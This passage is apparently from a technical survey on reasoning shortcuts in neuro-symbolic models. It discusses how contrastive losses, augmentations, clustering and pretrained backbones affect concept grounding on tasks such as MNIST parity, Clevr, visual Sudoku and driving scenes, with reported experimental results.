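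The outputs therefore contain all of the content and none of the style. But h can be any invertible function, so a single output need not correspond to a single concept. Two binary concepts can illustrate this, although the theorem assumes continuous variables. Let r mean "red light" and p mean "pedestrian". A network could have one output for r and another for whether exactly one of r and p is true. Both concepts can be worked out from these two outputs, but the second output doesn't correspond to either concept alone.

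The four combinations of two binary concepts can be recoded in 4! = 24 ways without losing information. Each output corresponds to a single concept, possibly negated or in the wrong position, in only eight of these. If the rule is that the car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, the combination with neither has to stay fixed and the other three can be rearranged, which leaves six recodings. One of these gives the intended concepts and another swaps them. In the other four, at least one output mixes the two concepts.

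Real augmentations also don't fully satisfy the assumptions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on rendered images of seven objects, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, with known positions, rotations and colours. They trained a network with InfoNCE and then tried to predict each property from its output. A perfect score is 1, and guessing the object class scores about 0.14.

| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Object colour | Background colour |
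|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

As expected, colour distortion erased the colours and crops erased the position. Small crops alone also reduced class prediction to chance, and only combining crops with colour distortion fully recovered it. This is more surprising, because none of these augmentations is meant to change an object's class, so the class should count as content in every row.

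When the researchers instead changed a property, such as the colours, before rendering the second image, the network recovered the class perfectly in every case. Operations on finished images are less precise. Rotating the picture, for example, also moves the object, and distorting its colours produces combinations that the renderer never would. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think the network may use such extra variation in place of the class. They also note that the theorem describes a perfect optimum with unlimited data, which real training doesn't reach.

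### How easy features crowd out others

With small crops, the network could match copies by background colour, largely without using the object's class. Researchers call it feature suppression when a model uses only some of the useful features and ignores the rest. The ignored features are still present in the augmented copies, but the loss is already low without them.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that better optimisation does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. They assume that an image has several independent features, each spread evenly over a sphere, and that the network's output lies on a sphere of the same dimension. For any one feature, some networks with the lowest possible InfoNCE loss distinguish it and others ignore it completely. For example, a network that encodes only colour can reach this minimum by giving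 both copies of an image the same output and spreading its outputs evenly, and so can a network that encodes only shape.

This does not contradict the theorem about content and style. The theorem assumes the network has one output for each content variable, so a single feature can't fill the whole space. When von Kügelgen and colleagues used too few outputs, the network learned a mixture that left out part of the content, and when they used too many, it also encoded some style. Developers rarely know the right number for photographs.

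In experiments, the network usually represents the easier feature better. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 networks on images that each combined one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. The networks with lower contrastive loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Lowering the temperature improved the representation of shape and texture but made that of colour worse. Adjusting the temperature therefore trades one concept against another, which is of limited use when the rules depend on both.

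Their own remedy, implicit feature modification, moves the output vectors of each image's negatives towards the image's own vector and moves the partner's vector away from it. This weakens whatever difference the network currently relies on, so the network has to find another. Training on both the original and modified vectors reduced suppression without the same trade-off.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, found that a large object can keep a contrastive model from learning to recognise a small one, which is especially worrying for street scenes. They placed two handwritten digits on a canvas of 112 by 112 pixels. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. After SimCLR training, they measured how well a simple classifier could recognise each digit from the features. When the digits were the same size, accuracy was 98.7% for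 both. When the second digit was 80 pixels wide, accuracy was 99.4% on that digit but only 20.3% on the small one, not far above the 16.5% of an untrained network. Lowering the temperature raised accuracy on the small digit to 39.9%.

Accuracy did not fall in a related test with up to eight digits of equal size, so having several objects in an image was not the problem. The small digit was not too hard to see either, since a network trained on labels recognised it 99.0% of the time next to the largest neighbour. In a neuro-symbolic model, the label loss may therefore preserve the concept of a small object, provided the label depends on that object. It does not help preserve the concept of a distant pedestrian in front of a red light, because the car has to stop anyway.

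Even a feature that carries very little information can crowd out others. Chen, Luo and Li added channels to MNIST images that encoded a random number, which the augmentations left unchanged. A few bits were enough to prevent the network from learning the digits. A larger batch can offset this in principle, but each extra bit multiplies the required batch size, which soon exceeds the whole dataset. A timestamp in the corner of a dashcam video could plausibly have the same effect if crops and colour shifts leave it readable.

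*Learning the Unlearned* (2024) notes that few methods address suppression directly and proposes training in stages, each of which learns new features while preserving the earlier ones. It also describes the same problem in models trained on images and text together. CLIP, a widely used example, gives some images with different meanings unreasonably similar features.

### Separate spaces for separate augmentations

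Training with colour shifts can help a network recognise shapes but ruin its colour concept. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) avoids this trade-off with leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC), which gives the network several output spaces. One space is invariant to all augmentations, and each of the others is sensitive to one augmentation and invariant to the rest.

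Using rotation and colour shifts, the program makes four altered copies of a photograph. Compared with the first copy, the second has the same rotation but a different colour shift, the third has the same colour shift but a different rotation, and the fourth differs in both. In the colour-sensitive space, the third copy is the match for the first, and the second and fourth count as negatives although they show the same photograph. The network can only tell the match from these negatives by colour, so the features shared by all the spaces have to retain colour.

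Xiao and colleagues tested this by using a simple classifier to predict which of four directions an image was turned in. A standard contrastive model reached 61.1% accuracy. Adding rotation to its augmentations cut this to 43.3%, and always giving both copies of an image the same rotation raised it only to 45.5%. LooC with rotation reached 65.2%. Its accuracy at recognizing 100 object classes was slightly lower than the standard model's, at 80.2% compared with 81.0%.

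*Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) applies this idea to music, with one output space for each augmentation of interest. *InfoNCE: Identifying the Gap Between Theory and Practice* (2024) also combines different sets of augmentations, but in a single shared space.

In a neuro-symbolic model, the loss could treat each concept separately, comparing colour outputs only between copies with unchanged colours, and shape outputs between copies with any colours. The developer would need to know which augmentation affects which concept, but checking the augmentations requires that anyway. LooC itself protects only the features, so the concept head can still merge red and yellow.

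### Whole scenes or single objects

Crops are riskiest when applied to a whole scene. If crop sizes are drawn uniformly between 8% and 100% of the image area, the average crop covers 54% of the image, so a small pedestrian at a random position is missing from about 46% of crops. In many pairs, only one crop shows the pedestrian, but the loss is still lower when the model gives both crops the same output.

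The network can satisfy the loss by ignoring pedestrians. It can also predict them from features in both crops, such as a pavement or a zebra crossing, in which case its "pedestrian" concept represents places where people often walk. Limiting crops to between 90% and 100% of the area reduces the share of missing pedestrians to about 5%. But pedestrians are still smaller than the buildings and cars, which the network may encode instead.

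The alternative is to cut out the objects first and augment each one separately. For Clevr, Bortolotti and colleagues trained an object detector to find the two to four objects in each scene, then used one network to process each cut-out separately. Because each object fills its own picture, a mild crop can't remove it, and the network can't ignore a small object in favour of a larger one beside it. Marconato and colleagues add that the network can't confuse one object's concepts with another's.

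Cutting out objects doesn't make colour shifts or flips any safer, and it can also remove information. If the program resizes every cut-out to the same dimensions, a small cube looks like a large one. A cut-out of a traffic light no longer shows which lane the light controls. False negatives can also become more common, because a batch of cut-out traffic lights contains many that show the same colour.

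Street scenes are also much harder to divide into objects than Clevr images. According to Marconato and colleagues, tasks like BDD-OIA require either hand-drawn boxes around the objects, which are seldom available, or a detector, which introduces errors. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the concept network never receives that part of the image, and no choice of augmentations can recover it.

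## Experiments with contrastive losses on tasks with rules

In theory, a contrastive loss on the concept outputs should prevent collapse, but would not determine which output stands for which concept or rule out mixed concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues ran the most direct test in 2025, on a model that learns its rules as well as its concepts. The contrastive loss reduced collapse but did not improve the concepts. Researchers had more success with clustering on digit addition and Sudoku, because the labels in those tasks contain more information about the digits.

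### Six models without a contrastive loss

Bortolotti and colleagues first compared six models on MNIST-SumParity. Only DeepProbLog received the parity rule, and the other five had to learn a rule from the labels:

- The concept bottleneck model predicts digits and then computes the label from them with a simple, readable layer. Its developers usually train it on concept labels, but here it had none.
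- Deep Symbolic Learning (DSL) learns a truth table that gives a label for every pair of digits. It uses fuzzy logic, and a variant uses probabilities instead.
- An ensemble trains several concept networks on one learned truth table.
- The self-explaining network weights its concepts differently for each image and also has to reconstruct the image from them.

Before scoring the concepts, the researchers renamed each model's outputs by Hungarian matching, so a model that had merely exchanged the names would get a perfect score. The results are averages over five runs:

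| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Concept accuracy | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (rule given) | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| DSL | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| DSL with probabilities | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Ensemble | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

We would expect a concept F1 of 0.07 from a model that only distinguishes odd digits from even ones. Suppose matching labels its "odd" output 1 and its "even" output 0. The model then labels every 1 correctly, but only a fifth of the images it labels 1 are 1s, so the F1 for that digit is 0.33. The F1 for 0 is the same, and the F1 for each of the other eight digits is zero. The average F1 is therefore 0.07, with an accuracy of 0.20 and a collapse of 0.80, almost exactly matching the results for both versions of DSL.

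The learned rules were no better. To test them separately, the researchers renamed the true digits to match each model's outputs and fed them into that model's rule layer. F1 scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, while guessing between odd and even would give about 0.5.

The other tasks with shortcuts gave similar results. On Clevr, concept F1 was 0.25 for DeepProbLog and 0.19 for the concept bottleneck model, although both had a label F1 of 0.99. On the real driving scenes of BDD-OIA, the two models scored 0.44 and 0.43 on concepts but predicted the labels less well.

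In MNIST-Add, the label is the sum of the two digits and training covers all pairs, so the task has no shortcuts if the same network reads each digit separately. Both models reached a concept F1 of 0.99, but the concept bottleneck model needed a small entropy term that rewards it for spreading its predictions across the digits. Without this term, its concept F1 fell to 0.74 and the F1 of its learned rules fell from 1.00 to 0.37. On the parity task, the term barely changed concept F1, which was 0.09 with it and 0.08 without it. Encouraging a model to use all its concepts seems to help when the labels determine what those concepts should be.

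### Adding the contrastive loss

Bortolotti and colleagues then tried three remedies on the concept bottleneck model, separately and combined: InfoNCE applied to its predicted concept distribution, a stronger entropy term, and a reconstruction term.

In the same experiment, they varied two kinds of supervision from none to complete. Concept supervision gave the model the true values of some digits, starting with 3 and 4 and adding two more at each step. Knowledge supervision fed true digit pairs into the rule layer and trained it to output the right label.

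The researchers plotted the results as curves and did not list exact values. The contrastive loss consistently reduced collapse, both alone and combined with the other two terms. But none of the three terms, alone or combined, improved concept F1 or the learned rules. Concept supervision improved all three measures, while knowledge supervision had little effect. The trends were similar on Clevr, where the contrastive loss was the only one of the three terms they tested.

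The loss weights limit what we can conclude. On the parity task, the weight was 1 for entropy, 0.1 for the contrastive loss and only 0.01 for reconstruction, so we learn little about what stronger reconstruction would do. The contrastive weight is also quite low. In the earlier example with this weight, separating the last two merged digits lowered the total loss by only about 0.006. The researchers kept only the models with the best label F1 on validation data, which is sensible for comparing models that have all solved the task. But when a task has shortcuts, we can't use label F1 to tell which weight gives the best concepts.

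The concept supervision experiments also don't show whether a contrastive loss makes a small number of labels more effective. At the 20% step, the model had labels for two digits and none for the other eight. A developer who wanted to name ten well-separated clusters would instead label a few images of every digit.

Even complete concept labels did not ensure that the model learned the correct rules. In another experiment, the training data left out all pairs with an even digit before an odd one. Without supervision, the concept bottleneck model had a label F1 of 0.01 on these pairs. One rule that fails this way converts each digit to 0 or 1 according to its parity and subtracts the second from the first, which gives 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one but −1 for the reverse order. The F1 on the omitted pairs rose to 0.40 with all concept labels, and to 0.97 with complete knowledge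 supervision as well.

### Why less collapse did not mean better concepts

Wrong concept names cannot explain the low concept F1, because the researchers had already chosen the best renaming. A contrastive loss that separated the ten digits perfectly would therefore have produced a concept F1 close to 1. In a model that learns its rules, swapping names isn't a mistake, since the rule layer can adapt to the new names.

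The baseline results suggest instead that some models give different outputs to images of the same digit. Suppose a model gives all images of a digit the same output, though it may merge several digits. After matching, each output it uses is correct for one digit, so if the digits are equally common, accuracy should be about 1 minus the collapse score. DSL fits this, with expected and actual accuracy both at 0.20. DeepProbLog should reach 0.64 but gets 0.47, and the self-explaining network should reach 0.99 but gets 0.53. The self-explaining network uses all ten outputs, yet almost half of the images are still assigned to the wrong digit after the best matching.

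A model with low collapse and low concept F1 must have a similar problem. It may use some outputs for only a few stray images or have learned mixed concepts.

Mixed concepts seem the more likely explanation for the contrastive model. Spreading many images over all ten outputs lowers InfoNCE considerably, while using an output for only a handful of images barely lowers it. Mixed concepts can spread the images just as well as the correct digits can, as in the earlier example of upright and slanted 3s and 5s. The model's confusion matrix would show whether it learned mixed concepts.

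Collapse is also the easiest of these measures to improve without learning anything useful. On BDD-OIA, the concept bottleneck model had a collapse score of 0.06 and DeepProbLog had 0.88, yet their concept F1 scores were almost identical. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck model's collapse may be low only because the model was far from a good solution.

Collapse can vary a lot even when the task allows the same solutions. When the training data for the parity task left out the pairs with an even digit first, DeepProbLog's collapse score fell from 0.36 to 0.08, and its concept F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.59. The omitted pairs rule out no groundings that the other pairs allow, so the difference must come from how training proceeds.

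### Learned rules and fixed rules

These results are harder to apply to models with fixed rules, because learning the rules allows many more wrong solutions. For a reduced version of the parity task, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 64 shortcuts with fixed rules and about 100,000 with learned ones.

A learned rule layer could, for instance, use seven outputs for odd digits and three for even ones. This would use all ten outputs, but three outputs can't separate five even digits, and some odd digits would be split across several outputs. The fixed parity rule prevents this by reserving five outputs for each parity. A contrastive loss might therefore improve DeepProbLog's matched concept F1 more than it did the concept bottleneck model's, although DeepProbLog could still mix up digits of the same parity.

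Names matter more, however, when the rules are fixed. DeepProbLog's concept accuracy of 0.47 is measured after matching. Without matching, the symmetry argument implies that only about 10% of its digit names should be expected to be right. A fair test of a contrastive loss on such a model should report accuracy both with and without matching, because the loss may improve the matched score without improving the names.

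### Digit addition, where the rule can name the clusters

For some rules, preventing collapse is enough to determine which label belongs to which class. Sansone and Manhaeve tested this in 2023 on a task in which the third of three digits is the sum of the first two. Trained on this rule alone, DeepProbLog classified every image as 0, so its accuracy was 10% regardless of the number of training examples.

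Their own method, GEDI, trains a single network with several objectives:

- A generative objective teaches the network to distinguish realistic images from unrealistic ones that it generates itself.
- Clustering objectives reward similar outputs for two altered copies of an image and an even distribution of images over the ten clusters.
- A logical objective raises the probability, calculated by DeepProbLog, that the first two digits add up to the third.

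Two measures separate the quality of the clusters from the correctness of their names. Normalised mutual information (NMI) indicates how much an image's cluster reveals about its digit, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything, and ignores the names. Accuracy counts an image as correct only if its cluster has the right name. The 2023 results are averages over five runs:

| Training examples | Clustering without the rule: accuracy | Clustering without the rule: NMI | Clustering with the rule: accuracy | Clustering with the rule: NMI |
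|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Without the rule, the clusters improved with more data, but their names remained close to random. With the rule and 10,000 examples, almost every digit had the right name. The rule also improved the clusters themselves, because confusing two digits makes some sums wrong.

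In the middle row, with 1,000 examples, the clusters were already good, but accuracy averaged only 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.26 between runs. Only 55 ordered pairs of digits have a one-digit sum, so 1,000 examples probably cover them all. If so, every wrong naming that keeps the digits distinct breaks the rule, and the naming errors are not reasoning shortcuts. Training presumably stopped at a suboptimal solution, which suggests that the network may fail to find the right names even when the rule determines them.

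In a later version from 2024, Sansone and Manhaeve got better results with little data. Median accuracy was 0.42 with 100 examples, 0.96 with 1,000 and 0.97 with 10,000. Here they used the logical objective in place of the term that compares augmented copies of an image. Since the digits separated without that term, the result is evidence for spreading images over clusters, not for contrastive learning as such.

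The digit experiment doesn't show how much each remaining term contributed, but tests on simpler data give some indication. Sansone and Manhaeve trained GEDI to separate two crescents of points and, in another test, two rings. Without the term for even clusters, NMI was zero on both. Without the generative term, it was 0.98 on the crescents and 0.83 on the rings, compared with 0.94 and 1.00 for the full method. The generative term didn't improve clustering on three collections of real images. The term for even clusters therefore probably prevented the digits from collapsing.

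That term suits the addition task well. If all 55 additions are equally common, zeros make up 12.7% of the images and nines 7.3%, so the clusters are similar in size. Sansone and Manhaeve acknowledge that their method requires knowing the number of classes and their frequencies in advance, which is rarely possible for street scenes without concept labels.

### Visual Sudoku, where the labels supply the names

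In visual Sudoku, the given digits are handwritten images and the model has to fill in the empty cells. SATNet, a neural network layer that learns logical rules from examples, seemed to solve this task without labels for the digit images. Its developers reported that it completed 63.2% of test puzzles correctly.

The success depended on hidden concept labels. Chang, Flokas and colleagues explained why in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023, first presented in 2020). SATNet's output included the cells already filled in, and training compared the whole output with the solved puzzle. The solution contains the true digits of those cells, so training taught the image network to recognise them directly. When Chang and colleagues removed these cells from the comparison, SATNet solved no puzzles, and the image network never recognised digits better than chance.

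In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) got SATNet to work without the leaked labels by first clustering the images with InfoGAN, which learns to generate images from a random code. One part of the code can take only a fixed number of values, and training rewards the network when that value can be recovered from the generated image. On MNIST, the learned values correspond closely to the digits. The method uses no contrastive loss or augmented copies.

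The clusters have arbitrary names, and the rules of Sudoku alone can't determine which digit each one represents. Swapping all the 4s and 7s in a solved puzzle gives another valid solution, as does any of the 9! = 362,880 ways of renaming the digits. But the training labels give the true digits for the cells that were empty. If one of these cells contains a 7, none of the images in its row can show a 7. Over many puzzles, such facts reveal which digit each cluster represents.

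To use this information, Topan and colleagues kept the image network fixed while SATNet learned the rules. For every cluster i and digit j, they calculated

P(i, j) = exp(−BCE(yⱼ, ŷᵢ)).

Here ŷᵢ lists the predicted probability of cluster i in each cell, and yⱼ is 1 in the cells labelled j and 0 elsewhere. BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they differ. P(i, j) is therefore 1 if SATNet predicts cluster i in exactly the cells that contain digit j. The training loss is

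L = 1 − the average over all clusters i of the largest P(i, j),

although in practice they replaced the maximum with a smoother function. The loss is zero when the predictions are correct apart from the names, so SATNet can start learning the rules before anyone knows what the clusters mean.

At the end of this stage, SATNet filled in only 22.3% of cells correctly, about twice what guessing would give, but that was enough to match the clusters to the digits. Topan and colleagues then fixed the digit assigned to each cluster, returned to the ordinary loss, trained the image network and SATNet together, and added a small correction layer as a last step. The final system solved 64.8% of puzzles, compared with 66.5% for SATNet with the leaked labels and 0% without them.

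The last round of training improved the rules and also raised the image network's accuracy from 95.6% after clustering to 98.9%. Each puzzle contains about 36 digit images. If errors are independent, the network reads all of them correctly in only 20% of puzzles at 95.6% accuracy, but in 67% at 98.9%. Most of the remaining failures could therefore come from misread digits.

The method depends on good initial clusters. The later stages failed when clustering accuracy was below about 88%, and four out of ten InfoGAN runs fell short of what the method needed. At 88%, the network would read every digit correctly in only about 1% of puzzles, which may explain why SATNet could no longer learn the rules. The 64.8% figure describes only runs in which clustering had succeeded.

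### The missing tests with fixed rules

In the August 2026 version of their survey, Marconato and colleagues describe contrastive learning as an effective remedy. But their table of remedies marks it as not evaluated on any of the four groups of tasks covered (digit arithmetic, Kandinsky patterns, Clevr and BDD-OIA). This doesn't contradict the 2025 experiments, because the survey deals separately with models that learn their rules. The table also marks smoothing the concept probabilities and editing the rules as not evaluated on any of the four groups.

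For models that use too few concepts, the survey recommends contrastive learning, entropy or reconstruction, followed by renaming the outputs. This may not be enough, since on the parity task the contrastive loss reduced collapse but still left concepts that renaming couldn't repair. For mixed concepts, the survey suggests combining contrastive learning with concept labels, which requires annotation.

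MNIST-Half would be a good first test. Both of its shortcuts merge digits, so a contrastive loss that keeps the digits apart should leave only the correct names. Researchers could train DeepProbLog with and without the loss and score its digit predictions without matching. If the names were still wrong, the cause would be the training or the augmentations, because the rule allows no other way to keep the digits apart.

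## How a pretrained backbone enters the model, and why it could help

The networks in most of these experiments learned to recognise digits and shapes from the task's own images. A pretrained backbone provides features already learned from other data, often millions of photographs. The rules and the label loss stay the same, so any grounding that satisfied them before still does. However, the backbone can change whether the network is able to represent that grounding and how likely training is to reach it.

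### Routes into the model

The simplest route is to freeze the backbone. It turns an image x into a feature vector z, and a concept head, usually one linear layer, turns z into concept probabilities:

p(c | x) = softmax(Wz + b).

W has one row of weights for each concept value, and b adds a constant to each value's score. With ten digits and 768 features, a common size, training adjusts 7,690 numbers and leaves the millions in the backbone unchanged. The head can also work on single objects. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2026) averages the features inside each object's bounding box and uses a linear layer to predict the object's material, size and position. That layer was trained on the true values, whereas in a neuro-symbolic predictor it would be trained through the rules.

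In fine-tuning, training starts from the pretrained weights and changes them too. NeSyGPT, the system in *The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2024), fine-tunes the vision-language model BLIP to extract concepts before learning any rules.

An object detector can also supply the features. It finds the objects, then either the detector or a second network computes a vector for each crop. Finally, developers can pretrain on the task's own images, with a contrastive loss or the kind of clustering that Topan and colleagues used for Sudoku. This adds no outside knowledge, so a contrastive version still depends just as much on the augmentations.

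### What different kinds of pretraining reward

A backbone trained on ImageNet labels learns to separate object classes. Its loss does not reward encoding differences within a class, such as the colour of a car, though its features may still retain them.

CLIP trains on captioned images with a contrastive loss that pairs each image with its own caption and uses other captions as negatives, so it keeps the information that captions tend to mention. Marconato and colleagues think that matching huge numbers of captions probably forces a model to separate elementary concepts such as colour and shape. They compare this matching to concept supervision and to training on many tasks at once.

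The DINO family uses self-distillation on images without captions, so its features reflect visual similarity. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a CLIP feature that responds to car accidents, plane crashes and cartoon crashes alike. In DINOv2, it reports features for visual details such as crumpled metal, but no single feature for accidents in every style. A linear head could therefore detect accidents from a single CLIP feature, but would have to combine several DINOv2 features.

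### An early example with a detector

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan et al., 2019) combined pretrained features with symbolic reasoning well before today's large vision models. The system answers questions about Clevr scenes, such as "What is the shape of the red object?" A detector pretrained on 4,000 scenes with known bounding boxes locates the objects. A second network, pretrained on ImageNet, computes features for each object and for the whole scene. The scene features help with relative properties such as size.

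For each attribute, a small learned layer maps these features into a separate space where every concept is a vector. The closer an object's shape vector is in direction to the vector for "cube", the higher the probability that the object is a cube. The system translates the question into a program, which combines these probabilities into an answer. Errors in the answer train the feature network, the attribute layers and the concept vectors.

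After training on 5,000 images, the system classified object properties with about 99% accuracy. ImageNet pretraining contributed little to this accuracy. When Mao and colleagues started the feature network from random weights, shape accuracy fell from 98.7% to 97.5%, and accuracy on the other concepts barely changed. Two other question-answering networks did worse with the pretrained object features than with their original inputs.

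The questions probably mattered more. The answer "cube" is itself a concept label, unlike "odd" or "even". So this success doesn't show that pretrained features can compensate for labels that don't determine the concepts.

### Which groundings a small head excludes

A linear head on frozen features is limited in how it can sort the training images, whereas a large network can sort them almost arbitrarily. A classical result by Thomas Cover implies that a linear layer on 768 features can produce half of all the ways to divide 1,538 typical images into two groups, but practically none of the ways to divide ten times as many. For instance, if the features don't record slant, the head cannot learn the mixed concept that separates upright 3s and 5s from slanted ones.

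In the XOR task, a network that processes both bits together has 15 shortcuts. If the frozen features record the two bits, and each concept output is a linear function of them followed by a threshold, four of these shortcuts become impossible. They need an output that shows whether the bits differ, which such a function cannot compute. The other 11 remain. In one of them, the first output means "both bits are 1" and the second means "at least one bit is 1", so each concept still mixes the two bits.

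A small head does even less to prevent collapse. Suppose the images of each digit form a tight cluster in the feature space. With nine or more features, a linear layer can normally assign an output to each of the ten clusters independently. It can therefore still represent all 19,531,250 groundings that fit the parity labels, including the one that outputs only 0 and 1.

A theoretical guarantee described by Marconato and colleagues also supports this. It covers models that process each input separately with the same network. If the rule gives a different label to each pair of identical concepts, and all pairs can occur in training, the concept error goes to zero along with the label error. Addition meets the condition on labels because 3 + 3 and 5 + 5 have different sums, but parity doesn't because both sums are even. A simpler concept network needs fewer examples to reach this result, as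 long as it can represent the right concepts, so a small head saves data mainly where the labels already determine the concepts.

### The first steps of training

Pretrained features may also help by changing where training starts. The label loss raises the probability of concept assignments that fit the label, in proportion to their current probability. If two digits sum to 10 and the network assigns (2, 8) twice the probability of (3, 7), the training target keeps that two-to-one ratio. As Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, an untrained network's predictions contain no information about what the image shows, so the initial ratio is arbitrary.

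Early mistakes can then reinforce themselves. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes this in a method that picks one assignment consistent with the rules and uses it as a temporary concept label. Training the network on a wrong pick makes the same pick more likely next time.

The task in which a third digit is the sum of the first two shows how much the start of training can matter. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a strong enough entropy term, needed only to get training started, prevented the collapse to all zeros. The network still collapsed when the term had a weight of 2, sometimes found the right digits with a weight of 4, and always found them with a weight of 8.

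If 3s and 7s already have different features, the head can raise the probability of "0" for 3s without also raising it for 7s. What it learns from one 3 also applies to other 3s, so it can combine evidence from several sums sooner. This should make an early collapse less likely, but does not rule it out. Mao and colleagues trained first on scenes with three objects and gradually increased the number to ten. Without this gradual increase, concept accuracy stayed close to chance, even though the backbone was pretrained.

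### Why good features still have no names

Suppose the frozen features separate all ten digits perfectly, and training minimises the label loss plus a weight penalty, λ‖W‖². Exchanging the rows of W for 3 and 5, along with their constants in b, swaps the two names but changes neither the parity labels nor the penalty. As with the contrastive loss, a randomly initialised head is therefore equally likely to end up with any of the 28,800 one-to-one groundings.

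Using one head for both images at least keeps the digit names consistent between them. Separate heads must either both preserve parity or both reverse it, but each can otherwise rename the digits independently, which gives 2 × 14,400² = 414,720,000 one-to-one solutions.

Rules don't always permit this many renamings, and models don't always learn the ones that are permitted. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, distinguishes the renamings that the rules permit from those that the architecture can represent and those that training produces. In experiments on digit arithmetic, all 94 observed shortcuts occurred where a product was zero, so that one factor could be anything. Twelve other label values also allowed digits to be exchanged, but the models never exchanged them. However, no exchange fits every label in these tasks, so the result doesn't suggest that models would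 learn the right names in the parity task, where many exchanges fit every label.

CLIP can avoid the problem because its text encoder maps words into the same vector space as images. Developers can use the vectors for "red light" and "pedestrian" as the initial rows of the head. The link between each row and its name then comes from the captions CLIP was trained on, so it is only as reliable as CLIP's matching of those words to images.

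### When merging is cheaper than separating

Frozen features can also favour a shortcut over the intended grounding. For example, MNIST-Half has the four sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. One shortcut maps 2 to 3, 3 to 2 and 4 to 3, which merges the 2s with the 4s. Suppose the clusters for 2 and 4 overlap, so that a fraction ε of each digit's images have features that could belong to either, and that the head recognises all other images perfectly.

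Under the intended grounding, the head has to guess on the ambiguous images. Let q be the probability it gives to "2". In 2 + 3, an ambiguous 2 leads to the right sum with probability q. In 2 + 4, the probability is q if only the 2 is ambiguous and 1 − q if only the 4 is. If both are ambiguous, the two guesses have to differ, which has probability 2q(1 − q). With all four sums equally common, the average label loss is

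L = −¼ [2ε log q + ε log(1 − q) + ε² log 2],

and it is lowest at q = 2/3. The shortcut needs no guess, because it gives 2s and 4s the same output:

| Share of ambiguous 2s and 4s | Label loss, intended grounding | Label loss, 2 and 4 merged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.023 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.089 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.195 | 0 |

A contrastive loss on the concept outputs would penalise the merger only slightly. With a weight of 0.1, and the temperature and number of negatives from the earlier examples, merging 2 and 4 adds about 0.014 to the total loss. The merged grounding therefore has the lower total loss once more than about 3% of the 2s and 4s are ambiguous.

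### Freezing against fine-tuning

If the backbone stays frozen, this overlap remains however many labels the developer collects. Fine-tuning could separate the 2s from the 4s and reduce the loss of the intended grounding to zero. But the merged grounding already has zero loss with the current features, so training may well reach that solution first.

Fine-tuning can also destroy distinctions that the backbone already makes. If the head classifies both 3s and 5s as 1, the label loss moves the features of both towards the same row of the head's weights, and nothing keeps them apart. A frozen backbone would still separate them, and the developer could later train a better head. Developers can compromise by freezing parts of the model for a time, as Mao and colleagues did with the object concepts while their system learned relations.

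Outside neuro-symbolic models, freezing the vision encoder can hurt performance. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) compared two robot-control models that differed only in whether training changed the encoder, and freezing it reduced the success rate by 40%. However, those models learned from demonstrated robot movements, which contain far more information than a label such as "stop" and so are less likely to reward a wrong concept. Fine-tuning has risks even when the target is clear. In *If you can describe it, they can see it* (2024), CLIP learned new concepts when only its image encoder was fine-tuned, and a suitable learning rate limited how much it forgot. Fine-tuning the text encoder as well made its accuracy collapse.

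Shah, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing the trade-off under a logical loss in *Neural Feature-Adaptation for Symbolic Predictions Using Pre-Training and Semantic Loss*. Their task shows three chess pieces on a board of three by three squares, with handwritten digits standing for the pieces. The label is "safe", "draw" or "mate". They pretrained the network on concept labels, some of them deliberately wrong, and then fine-tuned it on the final labels through the rules. An explanation counted as correct only if the network identified the whole board correctly:

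| Preparation | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 0.1% |
| Pretraining, 10% corruption | 84.7% | 62.7% |
| Pretraining, 20% corruption | 80.3% | 48.1% |
| Pretraining, 30% corruption | 78.8% | 43.3% |
| No pretraining, squares cut out in advance | 95.4% | 94.7% |

Without pretraining, the network predicted most labels correctly but got almost no boards right. Fine-tuning also increased the number of correct explanations from the pretrained networks, so here the label loss corrected more errors than it introduced. But this pretraining taught the networks to name the pieces, whereas general-purpose pretraining does not. Cropping out each square helped even more and required no concept labels.

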